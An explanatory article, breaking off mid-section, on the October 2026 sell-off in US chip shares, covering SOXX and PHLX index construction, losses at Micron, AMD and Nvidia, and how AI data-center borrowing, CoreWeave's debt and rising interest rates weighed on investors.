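# The semiconductor share sell-off of October 2026: SOXX, Micron, AMD and Nvidia

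## What are SOXX, Micron, AMD and Nvidia, and where did chip shares stand before October 2026?

US-listed semiconductor shares fell for more than a week without a break in October 2026. The PHLX Semiconductor Index, which tracks 30 large chip companies, lost 15.7% over the eight trading sessions to 16 October, and SOXX, a fund that holds much the same companies, appears to have fallen for nine. Shares in Micron Technology and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) did worse than those of Nvidia, the world's most valuable chip company. All three companies depend on spending by a few very large technology companies that are building data centers for artificial intelligence (AI).

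### The three companies and their customers

Nvidia designs graphics processing units, or GPUs, chips that do many simple calculations at once. Gamers were the first large market for them. AI models consist mostly of very large multiplications, which GPUs also handle well. Nvidia now sells GPUs mainly to data center operators, often as complete systems with the networking equipment that joins thousands of them together. AMD is Nvidia's main rival in AI processors. It also sells central processors, the general-purpose chips that run ordinary computers and servers. Neither company owns the factories that make its most advanced chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them under contract.

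Micron makes memory chips in its own factories. Its main product is DRAM, the working memory that holds whatever a processor is using. It also makes NAND, which keeps data when the power is off. AI has added a third product, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because a GPU can calculate faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data. HBM consists of stacked layers of DRAM placed right beside the processor, with a much wider connection to it. VanEck, which runs its own semiconductor fund, credits demand for HBM and data-center chips with lifting Micron into that fund's five largest holdings. Micron's ordinary DRAM is nearly interchangeable with DRAM from its South Korean rivals, Samsung and SK Hynix, so its price rises and falls with supply and demand far more than the price of a GPU does.

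The final buyers in the chain are the hyperscalers, mainly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. The processors and memory in their new data centers count as capital spending, and most of what Nvidia, AMD and Micron earn from AI comes out of that budget. In mid-July 2026 Vivek Arya, the semiconductor analyst at Bank of America, put worldwide hyperscaler capital spending at about $851 billion for 2026 and $1.15 trillion for 2027, according to Benzinga's *Chip Stocks Are Having Their Worst Month Since 2008*. That is growth of 78% and then 35%. Even on this optimistic forecast, the yearly increase shrinks from roughly $370 billion to $300 billion, and chip sales depend on that increase to keep growing. The bank estimates that memory takes 35% to 40% of cloud companies' AI budgets, two to three times its historical share.

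### SOXX and the PHLX index

SOXX is the ticker symbol of the iShares Semiconductor ETF, an exchange-traded fund that BlackRock manages under its iShares brand. An exchange-traded fund owns a basket of shares and issues its own shares, which trade on an exchange like any company's. SOXX began in July 2001 and held about $48 billion at the end of June 2026. According to iShares, it follows the NYSE Semiconductor Index. The managers do not pick shares themselves or sell when prices drop. iShares' *2024 Prospectus* (2024) rules out temporary defensive positions in a falling market, so the fund falls when the shares it holds fall.

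The Philadelphia Stock Exchange created the older PHLX index in 1993, and Nasdaq, which now owns that exchange, runs it. SOXX followed the PHLX index until June 2021, when it switched to an index from Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), the owner of the New York Stock Exchange. ICE gave that index its present name in November 2023. News reports still confuse the two indexes. For example, Benzinga called the PHLX index SOXX's benchmark in July 2026.

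Both indexes hold the 30 largest US-listed chip companies that meet their conditions, and both base their weights on market capitalization, the total value of a company's shares. Nvidia would dominate if the weights depended on that alone, so both providers cap them. Nasdaq's *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index* (2026) sets out one system of caps, and Thairath Online and TradingView describe the other. The indexes also differ in how they treat American depositary receipts, the certificates through which foreign companies such as TSMC trade in New York.

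| | NYSE Semiconductor Index (followed by SOXX) | PHLX Semiconductor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | ICE | Nasdaq |
| Caps on the largest companies | 8% for each of the top five | 12%, 10% and 8% for the top three |
| Cap on every other company | 4% | 4% |
| Depositary receipts | No more than 10% of the index in total | No joint cap, but an issuer's size counts only the shares on deposit in the US |

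The caps apply when the provider resets the weights. Between resets, the weights drift with prices, so a holding can rise above its cap. ETF Central's *iShares Semiconductor ETF* lists Nvidia at 9.43% of SOXX, Micron at 8.9% and AMD at 8.22% on 31 August 2026. The iShares (2026) fact sheet shows a different order on 30 June, with Micron at 8.54%, AMD at 8.09% and Nvidia at 6.81%.

Micron, AMD and Nvidia together made up a little over a quarter of SOXX as autumn began. Their weights in October are less certain, especially AMD's. Direxion, which runs a fund on the five largest members of SOXX's index, listed them on 30 September as Micron, TSMC, Nvidia, Broadcom and SK Hynix. AMD was not among them, and if the September reset treated it as an ordinary member, its weight would have dropped to about 4%. Micron was 6.91% of SOXX on 24 November.

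Because of the caps, Micron and Nvidia count about equally in SOXX. In early June Nvidia was worth more than four times as much as Micron, judging by the dollar losses that news reports gave for each company on a single day. At the August weights, a 10% fall in Micron takes 0.89 percentage points off the fund, and a 10% fall in Nvidia takes off 0.94. A bad month for memory-chip shares can therefore pull SOXX down sharply even when Nvidia barely moves.

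### Price-earnings ratios

Investors usually judge whether a share is cheap by comparing its price with the company's earnings (profit) per share. The trailing price-earnings ratio is the price divided by earnings per share over the last four quarters. The forward ratio instead uses the earnings per share that analysts expect, usually over the next twelve months.

If a share costs $100 and the company earned $5 per share over the past year, the trailing ratio is 20. If analysts expect earnings of $10 per share over the coming year, the forward ratio is 10, and the share trades at "10 times forward earnings". If the analysts then halve their forecast to $5, the forward ratio doubles to 20, even though the price hasn't changed. A low forward ratio is therefore only as reliable as the forecast it uses, and earnings are hard to forecast for a company whose profits swing as widely as Micron's.

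The two ratios were far apart for chip shares in 2026 because analysts expected profits to grow so quickly. The iShares fact sheet put SOXX's trailing ratio at 76.4 at the end of June. That figure should be treated with caution, because under the fact sheet's own method any holding's ratio above 60 counts as 60, so the average cannot exceed 60. Bank of America's forward ratio for the PHLX index in mid-July, after a steep fall in prices, was 17.1, slightly below the 17.6 of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies.

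### Chip shares from January to September 2026

The returns that iShares publishes for periods ending on 30 September imply that SOXX gained about 9% in the first quarter of 2026. It nearly doubled in the second quarter, when the PHLX index rose 87.8%. These gains left chip shares very vulnerable to disappointing news.

In the first week of June, Broadcom, which designs custom AI chips for large customers, reported quarterly results that showed less demand for those chips than expected. The PHLX chip index had set a record on Wednesday 3 June. On Friday 5 June it fell 10.3%, its worst day since the pandemic sell-off of March 2020, and chip companies lost about $1.3 trillion in market value, according to Deep News' *Semiconductor Sector Suffers $1.3 Trillion Rout, Philadelphia SOX Index Posts Worst Drop*. Strong employment figures had also made investors fear higher interest rates, and the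 S&P 500 fell 2.6% the same day. Nvidia lost roughly 6%, AMD almost 11% and Micron 13%. Even after that, the chip index was up 73% for the year.

Buyers returned within days, and by 12 June the PHLX index had closed at 13,371, according to Google Finance's *PHLX Semiconductor Sector*, more than two and a half times its twelve-month low. The index reached a new record on 22 June. Before that session, SOXX stood at $639.50 and had returned 112.5% since January, compared with 9.8% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500, according to Trefis' *iShares Semiconductor ETF (SOXX)*.

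Chip shares lost a good part of these gains in July, when the PHLX index fell 21%, its worst month since October 2008. Vlastelica (2026), in *Wall Street’s favorite bet comes undone as chips whipsaw market*, reported that the index closed at least 4% higher or lower on nearly half the days of the month and swung by 2% or more between its high and its low in all 22 sessions. Investors had begun to doubt that hyperscalers could keep raising their spending. Open-source AI models, several of them Chinese, added to the doubt, since cheaper models that need less computing might reduce demand for chips. Arya responded that customers had already signed contracts for much of the demand. The four largest cloud providers had more than $2 trillion of contracted revenue still to deliver, though only a quarter of Microsoft's $627 billion was due within a year.

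The losses were very uneven. Micron fell 29% in July, its steepest monthly drop in more than a decade, and Intel fell 35%, while Nvidia and Broadcom rose. Sandisk, which makes NAND memory, lost almost half its value after gaining 858% in the first half of the year. Borrowing made the declines worse for some investors. Situational Awareness, a hedge fund with large AI investments, had to sell billions of dollars of technology shares to meet margin calls, which are lenders' demands for more collateral when the assets behind a loan lose value. Small investors, by contrast, put a record net $12 billion into semiconductor funds in the last week of the month.

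AMD's shares held up better over the summer than the memory makers' shares. They reached a record high in July, and White's *Semiconductor Stocks Rebound to Lead Stock Recovery* puts them 11% below that peak in early August, when Micron, Sandisk and two makers of storage drives were 26% to 40% below theirs. AMD's poor performance in October was therefore not just a repeat of July.

Arya counted nine drawdowns of more than 10% in the chip index since the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, or about one every five months. The average drawdown was 14% over 31 days. When Arya published the count in mid-July, the index was down 19% in 24 days, and Arya told clients this was "a summer reset, not a fundamental reversal". Arya also noted that the third quarter is historically the weakest for chip shares, which did worse than the S&P 500 in 10 of the last 16 years, and that the fourth and first quarters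 are the strongest.

The count shows that double-digit falls were a regular part of owning chip shares, even in very good years. It is weaker evidence that any particular fall will be short. The index set a record in June 2026, so every earlier drawdown had ended in a full recovery, and the starting point leaves out most of 2022, when SOXX lost 35%. The average also obscures some long declines. ETF Central gives SOXX's largest drawdown in the three years to October 2026 as 41%, which is hard to reconcile with a typical fall of 14% unless Arya's method splits a long slide into several shorter ones. The July decline also deepened after the note appeared. At its low in the last days of the month, the PHLX index was 29% below its June record, about twice the average in Arya's count.

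The rebound began on 30 July, after Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had confirmed their spending plans for the year and told investors to expect more in 2027. By 4 August, a large semiconductor fund run by VanEck had gained 14% in four sessions. The rebound did not last, and SOXX closed at $519.86 on 4 September, a little over 4% lower than a month before, according to Equibles' *SOXX · iShares Semiconductor ETF ETF*. SOXX fell about 20% over July and August together, roughly what the PHLX index lost in July alone, so August as a whole made little difference.

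SOXX did much better in September, gaining 11.2%, but still finished the third quarter down 11.3%. It was up 89% over the first nine months of the year. On 5 October its net asset value, the worth of its holdings per share, was $589.48, according to Trackinsight's *iShares Semiconductor ETF*. That was nearly double its January level but still about 10% below its June peak. The fund's own page lists much lower prices in late November, such as $137.89 on the 30th, evidently because of a three-for-one share split, so the October figures need to be divided by three for comparison.

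## What happened to chip shares between 6 and 16 October 2026?

The PHLX semiconductor index rose 4.7% in four sessions, from 12,628.62 on 30 September to 13,217.82 on Tuesday 6 October, which brought it within 10% of its June record. It then closed lower every day until Friday 16 October, when it finished at 11,137.29, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Rises 1.6%, Still 14.4% Below Oct. 6 Close* (2026). That was a fall of 15.7% in eight sessions. SOXX fell 16.3% over the same period, from $589.45 to $493.39, in prices from before the fund's share split.

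### The sessions in order

On 6 October, the day before the index began its run of losses, the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq composite both set records. The Nasdaq composite covers nearly all shares on the Nasdaq exchange and is heavily weighted towards technology.

The PHLX index opened 2% lower on Wednesday 7 October, at 12,944.57, according to *费城半导体指数开盘下跌2%，报12944.57点* (2026) in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻. It closed lower that day and on the next two, losing about 4.9% by Friday. The wider S&P 500 still finished the week higher.

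Memory shares dropped sharply on Monday 12 October, with SK Hynix down more than 4% in US trading. On Tuesday the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index fell more than 3% just after the open, then recovered nearly half of that within minutes (每日经济新闻, *费城半导体指数跌幅收窄至1.7%，盘初一度跌超3%*, 2026). It still closed lower. Applied Materials, which makes chip-factory equipment, had the largest fall in the S&P 500 that day after an investor event failed to restore confidence. Jeffrey Favuzza, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, told clients that one of their most common questions was why everything connected with AI was weakening. Meanwhile, Apple's market value closed above $5 trillion for the first time, so investors were not yet selling large technology companies in general.

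On Wednesday 14 October, the S&P 500 fell more than 1% for the first time in 53 sessions. US crude oil reached $101.91 a barrel, up from $89.44 on 6 October.

South Korea's stock market fell 8% on Thursday 15 October before New York opened. Five minutes into US trading, the PHLX semiconductor index was down 3.6%, its lowest level in nearly a month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Philadelphia Semiconductor Index drops 3.6% to its lowest level* (2026). TSMC had reported 41% revenue growth days earlier. Investors were also selling the bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power.

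The index opened nearly 2% lower on Friday 16 October, as 每日经济新闻's *费城半导体指数连续第八天下跌* (2026) reported, and this time there was no recovery. It closed down 3.8%, and SOXX lost 4.14%. Ehsan (2026), in *Chip Stocks Just Fell 8 Days in a Row*, listed losses across the whole industry:

- AMD fell 5.95%, Intel 5.79%, Micron 5.63%, Marvell 5.56% and Broadcom 4.52%.
- Among equipment makers, KLA fell 5.00%, Lam Research 4.87% and Applied Materials 4.82%.
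- Nvidia fell 1.43%.

The next table shows how the losses built up. The levels marked "about" are calculated from published percentage changes, and the SOXX figure for September is also adjusted for the split.

| Close on | PHLX index | Change since the date above | SOXX | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September | 12,628.62 | | about $568.60 | |
| 6 October | 13,217.82 | +4.7% | $589.45 | +3.7% |
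| 9 October | about 12,570 | −4.9% | – | – |
| 15 October | about 11,580 | −7.9% | about $514.70 | −12.7% since 6 October |
| 16 October | 11,137.29 | −3.8% | $493.39 | −4.1% |

The index's losses grew as the run went on, from an average of about 1.7% a day in the first three sessions to 2.4% a day in the last five. By the end, it was 23.9% below its 22 June record, more than the 20% drop that investors usually call a bear market, but still above its July low.

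### Why some reports count nine sessions

Most reports correctly counted eight falls in a row for the PHLX index, but SOXX seems to have started falling a day earlier. According to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *AI热潮突然降温！芯片股遭遇16个月最惨连跌，华尔街开始动摇* (2026), SOXX closed lower on Tuesday 13 October for the sixth session running, its longest losing run since May 2025. That puts its first fall on 6 October, and further falls on the 14th, 15th and 16th make nine. The PHLX index's run of eight means it cannot have fallen on 6 October.

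The loss on 6 October was probably tiny. SOXX's net asset value was $589.48 on 5 October, and its closing price the next day was $589.45. If the fund also closed at about its net asset value on the 5th, it lost three cents, or 0.005%. This is uncertain because a fund's closing price can differ from its net asset value by more than three cents, and the data provider may have dated the net asset value a day early. A loss that small would reconcile the eight-session and nine-session counts, and the total loss would be 16.3% to one decimal place over either period.

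SK Hynix may explain why the fund slipped while the index did not. It is in the index that SOXX follows but not in the PHLX index. Its shares fell for a seventh session in a row on 13 October, so they must have fallen on the 6th too. At a weight of 4%, a 3% fall in SK Hynix would take 0.12 percentage points off SOXX, far more than the fund's three-cent fall.

Holloway (2026), in *Chip Stocks' Losing-Streak Claims Diverge as SOXX Slides 11.6%*, noted at the time that reports disagreed about how long the losing streak lasted. Some of the confusion came from mixing figures for SOXX with those for the PHLX index. Ehsan, for example, reported SOXX's 16% loss over eight sessions, which is the PHLX index's count. The often-quoted loss of "about 15%" over nine sessions probably combines SOXX's nine sessions with the PHLX index's 15.7% loss, with the decimal cut off. SOXX itself lost more than 16%.

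Other figures differ because of their starting points. Holloway's 11.6% covers 20 days, so it includes some of September's gains. 鲍, in *美芯片股八连跌！2万亿美元市值蒸发，创2008年来最长跌势*, put the PHLX index's loss over the eight sessions at "over 13%", which is too low for a close-to-close loss. The figure may have been measured from the opening level on 7 October, when the index had already dropped 2%, which gives a loss of just under 14%.

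### How much SOXX, Micron, AMD and Nvidia lost

The choice of dates matters even more for the individual companies. The table gives percentage losses, with the PHLX index for comparison. A dash marks a missing figure.

| | 16 October only | Week to 16 October | Eight sessions to 16 October | Month to date, 16 October | Full October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHLX index | 3.8 | 11.4 | 15.7 | 11.8 | 15.4 |
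| SOXX | 4.1 | – | 16.3 | 13.2 | 17.1 |
| Micron | 5.6 | 14.6 | – | about 14 | – |
| AMD | 6.0 | – | 19 | about 13 | – |
| Nvidia | 1.4 | over 6 | – | – | – |

Press reports put the October losses at about 14% for Micron and 13% for AMD, which is less than Micron's 14.6% loss in a single week and AMD's 19% loss in eight sessions. The figures are consistent if the monthly losses run to 16 October, because they would then also include the gains of the first few days of the month. AMD would have risen about 7% between 30 September and 6 October, before its 19% fall. Micron would have been roughly level for the month on 9 October, so almost all of its October loss would have come in the following week.

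AMD fell nearly three percentage points more than SOXX from 6 October. But because it had risen earlier in the month, its month-to-date loss was about the same as the fund's.

Nvidia held up better, though Friday's trading exaggerates the difference. It lost 1.4% that day, while AMD and Micron lost nearly 6%, which Ehsan took as a sign that investors still favored the leading supplier of AI chips. Over the whole week, Nvidia lost more than 6%, a large fall for a company of its size but less than half of Micron's loss. 鲍 also reported that an index of memory-chip shares fell 17.6% that week, so Micron did slightly better than other memory-chip companies. At the August weights, Micron took about 1.3 percentage points off SOXX that week and Nvidia about 0.6.

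*Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (Ehsan, 2026) gives the full-month figures. The PHLX index lost 15.4% in October, slightly less than it lost over the eight sessions, because it had risen early in the month. It ended October 4% below its level on the 16th. The index's loss in October was smaller than its loss in July.

### How unusual was the run?

Reuters called it the index's longest losing run since October 2008, according to EconoTimes. The size of the loss was less unusual, because by 鲍's count it was the index's fifth pullback of at least 10% in 2026.

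If each day's direction were a coin toss, there would have been about nine runs of at least eight falls in the 18 years since October 2008. The chance of falls on eight particular days would be 1 in 256. A new run also needs a day without a fall just before it, which halves the chance to 1 in 512. A run could have started on any of about 4,500 trading days in that period.

If Reuters was right, the index had never had a losing run this long before, so such runs have been much rarer than coin tosses would suggest. Part of the reason is that chip shares rise more often than they fall. If the index falls on 46% of days, the expected number of such runs drops to about five, but the chance of having none is still below 1%. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the rest of the gap. Perhaps buyers tend to step in after several days of losses, and in October 2026 they took longer than usual.

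The number of consecutive falls doesn't measure how much investors lost. Eight straight falls of 0.1% add up to a loss of less than 1%, while one bad day in June brought a loss ten times as large without forming a run. A single close slightly above the previous one would have broken the run without changing the total loss much, and a few cents may decide whether SOXX's run lasted eight sessions or nine. A run is also no guide to what comes next. If each day were a coin toss, a ninth fall would be exactly as likely as the first, and the index in fact rose 1.6% on Monday 19 October.

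The comparison with 2008 is accurate about the length of the run but misleading in most other ways. The earlier run came during a collapse in which the PHLX index lost 13.0% in September 2008, 22.0% in October and 17.2% in November, falling 44% from 352.82 to 198.24. SOXX lost 52% that year. On 16 October 2026 it was still up 64.12% for the year with dividends included, according to Total Real Returns (2026), though it was 24.63% below its June peak. Many investors who sold in October 2026 still had large gains to protect, while those selling in 2008 held shares that had been roughly flat for two years.

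Ehsan's October article also contrasted the causes: a credit crisis in 2008, and in 2026 expensive oil, higher interest rates and doubts about whether spending on AI would pay off. The contrast is less sharp than that, because investors in October 2026 were also worried about borrowing, this time by the companies building data centers. But the banking system was not failing in 2026, so investors were not forced to sell almost everything at once.

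### The rest of the stock market

The losses were heavily concentrated in technology. The Associated Press figures in ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 10/16/2026* (2026) show how widely the main indexes differed in the week to 16 October:

| | Change in the week |
|---|---|
| Dow Jones Industrial Average (30 large companies) | +0.7% |
| S&P 500 | −1.9% |
| Russell 2000 (smaller companies) | −3.0% |
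| Nasdaq composite | −4.5% |
| PHLX index | −11.4% |

The PHLX index thus lost about six times as much as the S&P 500, which includes Nvidia, Micron, AMD and Broadcom. Friday's losses were also concentrated in technology. All but seven of the 75 technology companies in the S&P 500 fell, compared with only slightly more than half of the index as a whole, according to Altoona Mirror's *US markets weighed down by an extended tech sell-off* (2026). Probably fewer than half of the roughly 425 companies outside technology fell. Exxon and Chevron each gained about 2.5%, helped by high oil prices.

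Brian Jacobsen of the investment firm Annex thought the market's reaction was the most notable event of the week. He said that as AI shares fell, money moved into health care, finance, materials and small and medium-sized companies. The weekly figures support only part of this. The Dow's gain fits his account well, but smaller companies as a group did worse than the S&P 500 and held up only in comparison with technology.

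The VIX, which uses option prices to estimate how much the S&P 500 is likely to move over the next 30 days, barely reacted at first. It stood at 16.46 on 15 October, after seven straight falls in chip shares. Traders usually take a reading above 20 as a sign of serious worry. Ehsan concluded that the selling looked orderly, but the VIX is a poor guide to a fall in one industry. When chip shares drop and oil or health-care shares rise, the moves partly cancel out in the S&P 500, so the VIX can stay low while chip investors lose a great deal. The VIX rose briefly above 22 on Friday 16 October, when the losses had spread to Alphabet and Meta.

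### Estimates of market value lost

News reports measured the losses in trillions of dollars, but their figures do not all cover the same thing. 每日经济新闻's *费城半导体指数的成分股在近七个交易日中，累计抹去超过2万亿美元的市值* (2026) reported that the companies in the PHLX index had lost more than $2 trillion over seven sessions, including the one that had opened minutes earlier on 15 October. 鲍, citing the investor website Stocktwits, gave a loss of about $2 trillion for chip shares over all eight sessions. Friday's fall must have added a few hundred billion dollars to the loss, so at least one of these figures is loosely rounded.

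A rough check against the June sell-off suggests that about $2 trillion is a reasonable estimate of the loss. On 5 June the index fell 10.3% and chip companies lost about $1.3 trillion in market value, which implies that they had been worth about $12.6 trillion together. The index was at nearly the same level on 6 October, before it fell 15.7%, and 15.7% of $12.6 trillion is about $2.0 trillion. The index caps Nvidia's weight, and Nvidia's shares fell less than most, so the industry as a whole probably lost a smaller percentage than the index did.

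Ehsan's figure of more than $1 trillion for Friday 16 October alone covers technology shares in general, including Apple, Alphabet and Meta, so it should not be added to the chip losses or read as half of them.

Stocktwits also gave a larger estimate, about $4 trillion, for the loss since chip shares peaked. It adds up how much value each company had lost since its own 52-week high. Those highs came on different days, so the industry was never worth their sum, and the total overstates investors' combined loss. The overstatement is probably modest because most of the highs were close together. By 13 October, 22 of the 30 companies in the PHLX index were more than 20% below their highs, and nearly all of those highs dated from May or June. If both estimates are about right, roughly half of the decline from the peaks happened before the run began on 7 October.

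## Why did borrowing costs and AI spending worry investors?

Chip companies were still growing fast when their shares fell in October 2026. Investors were worried about the customers, and above all about how the customers would pay. Hyperscalers had begun to spend more on data centers than their businesses brought in, and smaller cloud companies relied heavily on loans, so rising interest rates became a threat to chip sales. The feared sequence had six steps:

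1. Hyperscalers' capital spending grows faster than the cash their businesses generate.
2. Hyperscalers and smaller data center companies borrow to buy chips.
3. Interest rates rise, so new loans cost more.
4. Lenders hesitate, starting with the weakest borrowers.
5. Data center companies delay projects, and investors expect fewer chip orders.
6. Chip shares fall.

By mid-October there was good evidence that companies were borrowing heavily and interest rates were rising, some evidence that lenders were hesitating, and almost none that chip orders were falling. But share prices depend on expected orders, so investors had reason to sell before customers canceled any orders.

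### Spending, cash flow and debt

Ehsan reported a calculation by Sebastian Raedler, an analyst at Bank of America, that consensus forecasts of hyperscaler capital spending had tripled from $330 billion in early 2025 to $1 trillion. This shows how far expectations had risen, but actual spending may have grown less. In June, the Swiss bank UBS's *Volatility in AI and tech do not derail the investment thesis* gave estimates of similar size, forecasting AI capital spending of $821 billion for 2026 and $986 billion for 2027.

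Even very profitable companies struggle to pay for AI infrastructure out of income. J.P. Morgan Asset Management concluded that hyperscalers' free cash flow no longer covered their infrastructure spending, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). Free cash flow normally means what remains after capital spending, so the firm presumably meant cash from operations. The firm estimated that the build-out would cost about $5 trillion in total through 2030 and expected about $2 trillion of that to come from investment-grade debt, the bonds and loans of financially strong companies.

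*The Economist* estimated that companies across the AI supply chain had already borrowed nearly $850 billion in 2026 and owed more than $3 trillion in total. Those figures include power utilities, which borrow a great deal anyway, but they leave out some commitments that don't count as debt. Meta, for example, owns 20% of a data center venture in Louisiana. It has agreed to lease the site from 2029 and has guaranteed part of the site's later value. Meta put its largest possible loss on the venture at $46 billion.

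Daniel O'Regan, an equity trader at Mizuho Securities, linked this borrowing to chip sales in a note that 金融界 quoted. AI spending was growing faster than companies' free cash flow, so they needed outside money to buy hardware. Over the previous few weeks, O'Regan had seen increasing signs that investors were no longer willing to fund AI "at any price". If money became harder to raise, companies might buy fewer chips.

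In August, *Broadcom's debt push signals AI compute is becoming Wall Street asset class* (Yu, 2026) had already described financing as a second bottleneck for the industry, after the supply of chips. The issue drew much more attention on Monday 12 October, when Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, spoke at a conference in Singapore. *‘They are in a casino’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quoted Hock Tan as saying that a lack of capital "might be the biggest constraint" on the AI industry, ahead of shortages of memory, processors or electricity. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, was on the same panel and named the rising cost of capital and doubts about returns as the main challenges, according to *英特尔、博通CEO警告算力基础设施需求仍将超过供应，资金获取能力或成AI热潮主要制约* (金融界, 2026).

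Hock Tan used OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as an example. OpenAI's revenue had reached an annual rate of $50 billion in September, but the company was still losing money because of the cost of training new models, which it expected to exceed $25 billion in 2026. Revenue growth at AI companies therefore did not prove that the data centers built for them would pay off.

The warning had some credibility because both executives sell chips for data centers and had little reason to exaggerate their customers' difficulties. But neither predicted weak demand. Hock Tan expected demand for computing power to exceed supply until 2029 or even 2030, according to 李, in *博通CEO：许多AI投资者如同赌场赌徒，AI发展最大制约因素是资本*. Such a shortage gives chip suppliers some protection, because a modest cut in their customers' funding shortens the waiting list before it reduces sales.

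### Inflation, oil and interest rates

The US Federal Reserve (the Fed) raised its benchmark interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point in September 2026, its first increase since 2023. On Wednesday 14 October, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that consumer prices had risen 0.6% in September, after 0.4% in August, and 3.7% over twelve months, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Gains 1.61% After Weekly Loss Exceeded 11%* (2026). At September's pace, prices would rise more than 7% in a year. Economists had expected lower inflation, and investors began to think the Fed might raise rates again at its meeting on 27 and 28 October.

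The yield on ten-year US government bonds, known as Treasuries, briefly rose above 5.30% that morning. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer earns at the current price, so it rises when the price falls. The Altoona Mirror reported that the ten-year yield reached its highest level since 2002 that month. Companies pay the Treasury yield plus a margin for the risk that they will default, so higher Treasury yields make borrowing more expensive for nearly everyone.

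Rising oil prices added to the worry about inflation. US crude rose above $100 a barrel on the day of the inflation report and gained 10.7% over the week as tensions in the Middle East grew. That rise came too late to affect the September figures, but it could push up the next ones.

Higher rates alone would not have made the build-out unaffordable. One extra percentage point on $850 billion of debt costs $8.5 billion a year, or about 1% of the AI capital spending that UBS forecast for 2026. Existing fixed-rate bonds would not cost more until companies had to replace them. If lenders refused to lend, that would be a much bigger problem, especially for companies that have to keep borrowing to stay in business.

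### CoreWeave

CoreWeave was the clearest example of such a company. It leads the neoclouds, young cloud businesses that buy Nvidia processors, often with borrowed money, and rent out the computing power. The processors lose value as newer ones arrive, so a neocloud must earn its money back quickly and then spend heavily again. Reuters' *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026) called the fall in CoreWeave's shares and bonds one of the deepest crises of confidence yet in the AI build-out.

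In the second quarter of 2026, CoreWeave's revenue rose 112% to $2.58 billion, but it lost $626 million. Its net interest expense was $640 million, about a quarter of its revenue and slightly more than its loss. CoreWeave planned capital spending of $35 billion to $39 billion for the year, almost three times the nearly $13 billion in revenue that analysts expected.

Reuters put CoreWeave's debt at about $50 billion, while other reports gave about $35 billion. The difference is mostly leases. EconoTimes reported that CoreWeave owed $35.1 billion in debt and another $16.5 billion in lease payments at the end of June.

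In April CoreWeave sold $2.75 billion of high-yield, or "junk", bonds that pay 9.75% a year and mature in 2031. Junk bonds pay more because the borrower is more likely to default. On 14 October the bonds traded at 81 cents on the dollar, according to MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026). A buyer at that price receives $9.75 a year for every $81 invested, or 12%. If CoreWeave repays in full, the buyer also gains $19 at maturity, which lifts the yield above 15% when spread over about four and a half years. On 15 October the yield passed 16%.

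The 15% yield on CoreWeave's existing bonds was a good guide to what new lenders would ask, although the company did not have to pay that rate on the bonds it had already sold. Each $10 billion borrowed at 15% instead of 9.75% would cost an extra $525 million a year, about a quarter of the loss analysts expected for 2026. David Royal, chief investment officer at the financial company Thrivent, said that many such companies borrow for fairly short periods and could not refinance at 15%.

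The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt through credit-default swaps also rose, from about 547 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) at the end of June to 881 on 12 October and about 1,000 on 15 October. At 1,000 basis points, insuring $10 million of debt costs $1 million a year.

Reuters translated that price into a nearly 63% chance of default within five years. That estimate is consistent with lenders losing half their money in a default. If they lost 60%, the same price would imply a chance of about 57%. Sellers of the insurance also charge extra for taking the risk, so the chance of default that investors expected was probably lower.

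CoreWeave's shares fell 15.5% on Wednesday 14 October and 11.9% on Friday, which accounts for practically all of their 25.2% loss that week. Nebius, another neocloud, also lost 25.2% that week. In *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*, Phillips and Peck (2026) found it hard to identify what set off Wednesday's selling, but thought higher interest rates might have contributed.

The company replied that its backlog of signed contracts "more than supports all of our debt obligations". The technology analyst Nick Patience put that backlog at $104 billion in early November. The backlog offers some protection, but CoreWeave only earns the money once it has built and equipped the data centers, which requires more financing. The fund manager Cathie Wood, the founder of ARK, sided with the company and bought more shares during the fall.

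Nvidia has invested in CoreWeave and also sells it processors, so if CoreWeave got into trouble, Nvidia could lose both sales and money on its investment. Jefferies had warned about such arrangements before October. The bank saw no sign of AI spending slowing, The Tribune reported, but thought investors might suddenly refuse to fund it. It expected circular deals, such as Nvidia financing OpenAI to buy Nvidia's chips, to make the damage worse. When a supplier helps pay for its own sales, demand can look stronger than it would be without that help.

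CoreWeave is too small to reduce chip demand much on its own. Its planned capital spending is less than 5% of the $821 billion that UBS forecasts for 2026. Bond investors watched it mainly as an early sign of trouble at other borrowers, most of which were still doing fine. On 13 October, US junk bonds yielded an average of 3.16 percentage points more than Treasuries. Bonds rated CCC, a very low grade, yielded 12.67 points more, up from 9.04 in early May. CoreWeave had a better rating than CCC, but its bonds were trading like CCC bonds.

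Some stock investors were also holding back. Firmus, an Australian data center company backed by Nvidia, withdrew its planned stock market listing on 9 October because too few investors would pay the asking price. Neoclouds and similar companies were therefore finding it harder to raise money. There was much less evidence that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, which buy far more chips, were having the same difficulty.

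### How higher interest rates lower share prices directly

Interest rates also affect chip shares even when chip orders don't change. The market analyst Fawad Razaqzada called higher rates a double problem for AI shares. They raise the cost of building data centers and reduce what future profits are worth today. When safe government bonds pay more, investors also want a higher return from shares, so they pay less for the same expected profits.

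A standard formula shows the size of this effect:

price = earnings / (required return − growth)

The Gordon growth model assumes that shareholders receive all the earnings and that earnings grow at the same rate forever. Suppose a company earns $5 per share, its earnings grow 5% a year and investors require a 9% return. The share is worth $5 / (0.09 − 0.05), or $125, which is 25 times earnings. If the required return rises to 9.5%, the value drops to $5 / (0.095 − 0.05), or about $111, which is roughly 22 times earnings. The price falls 11% even though expected earnings haven't changed.

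The effect is larger for companies that grow faster, because more of their value comes from profits far in the future:

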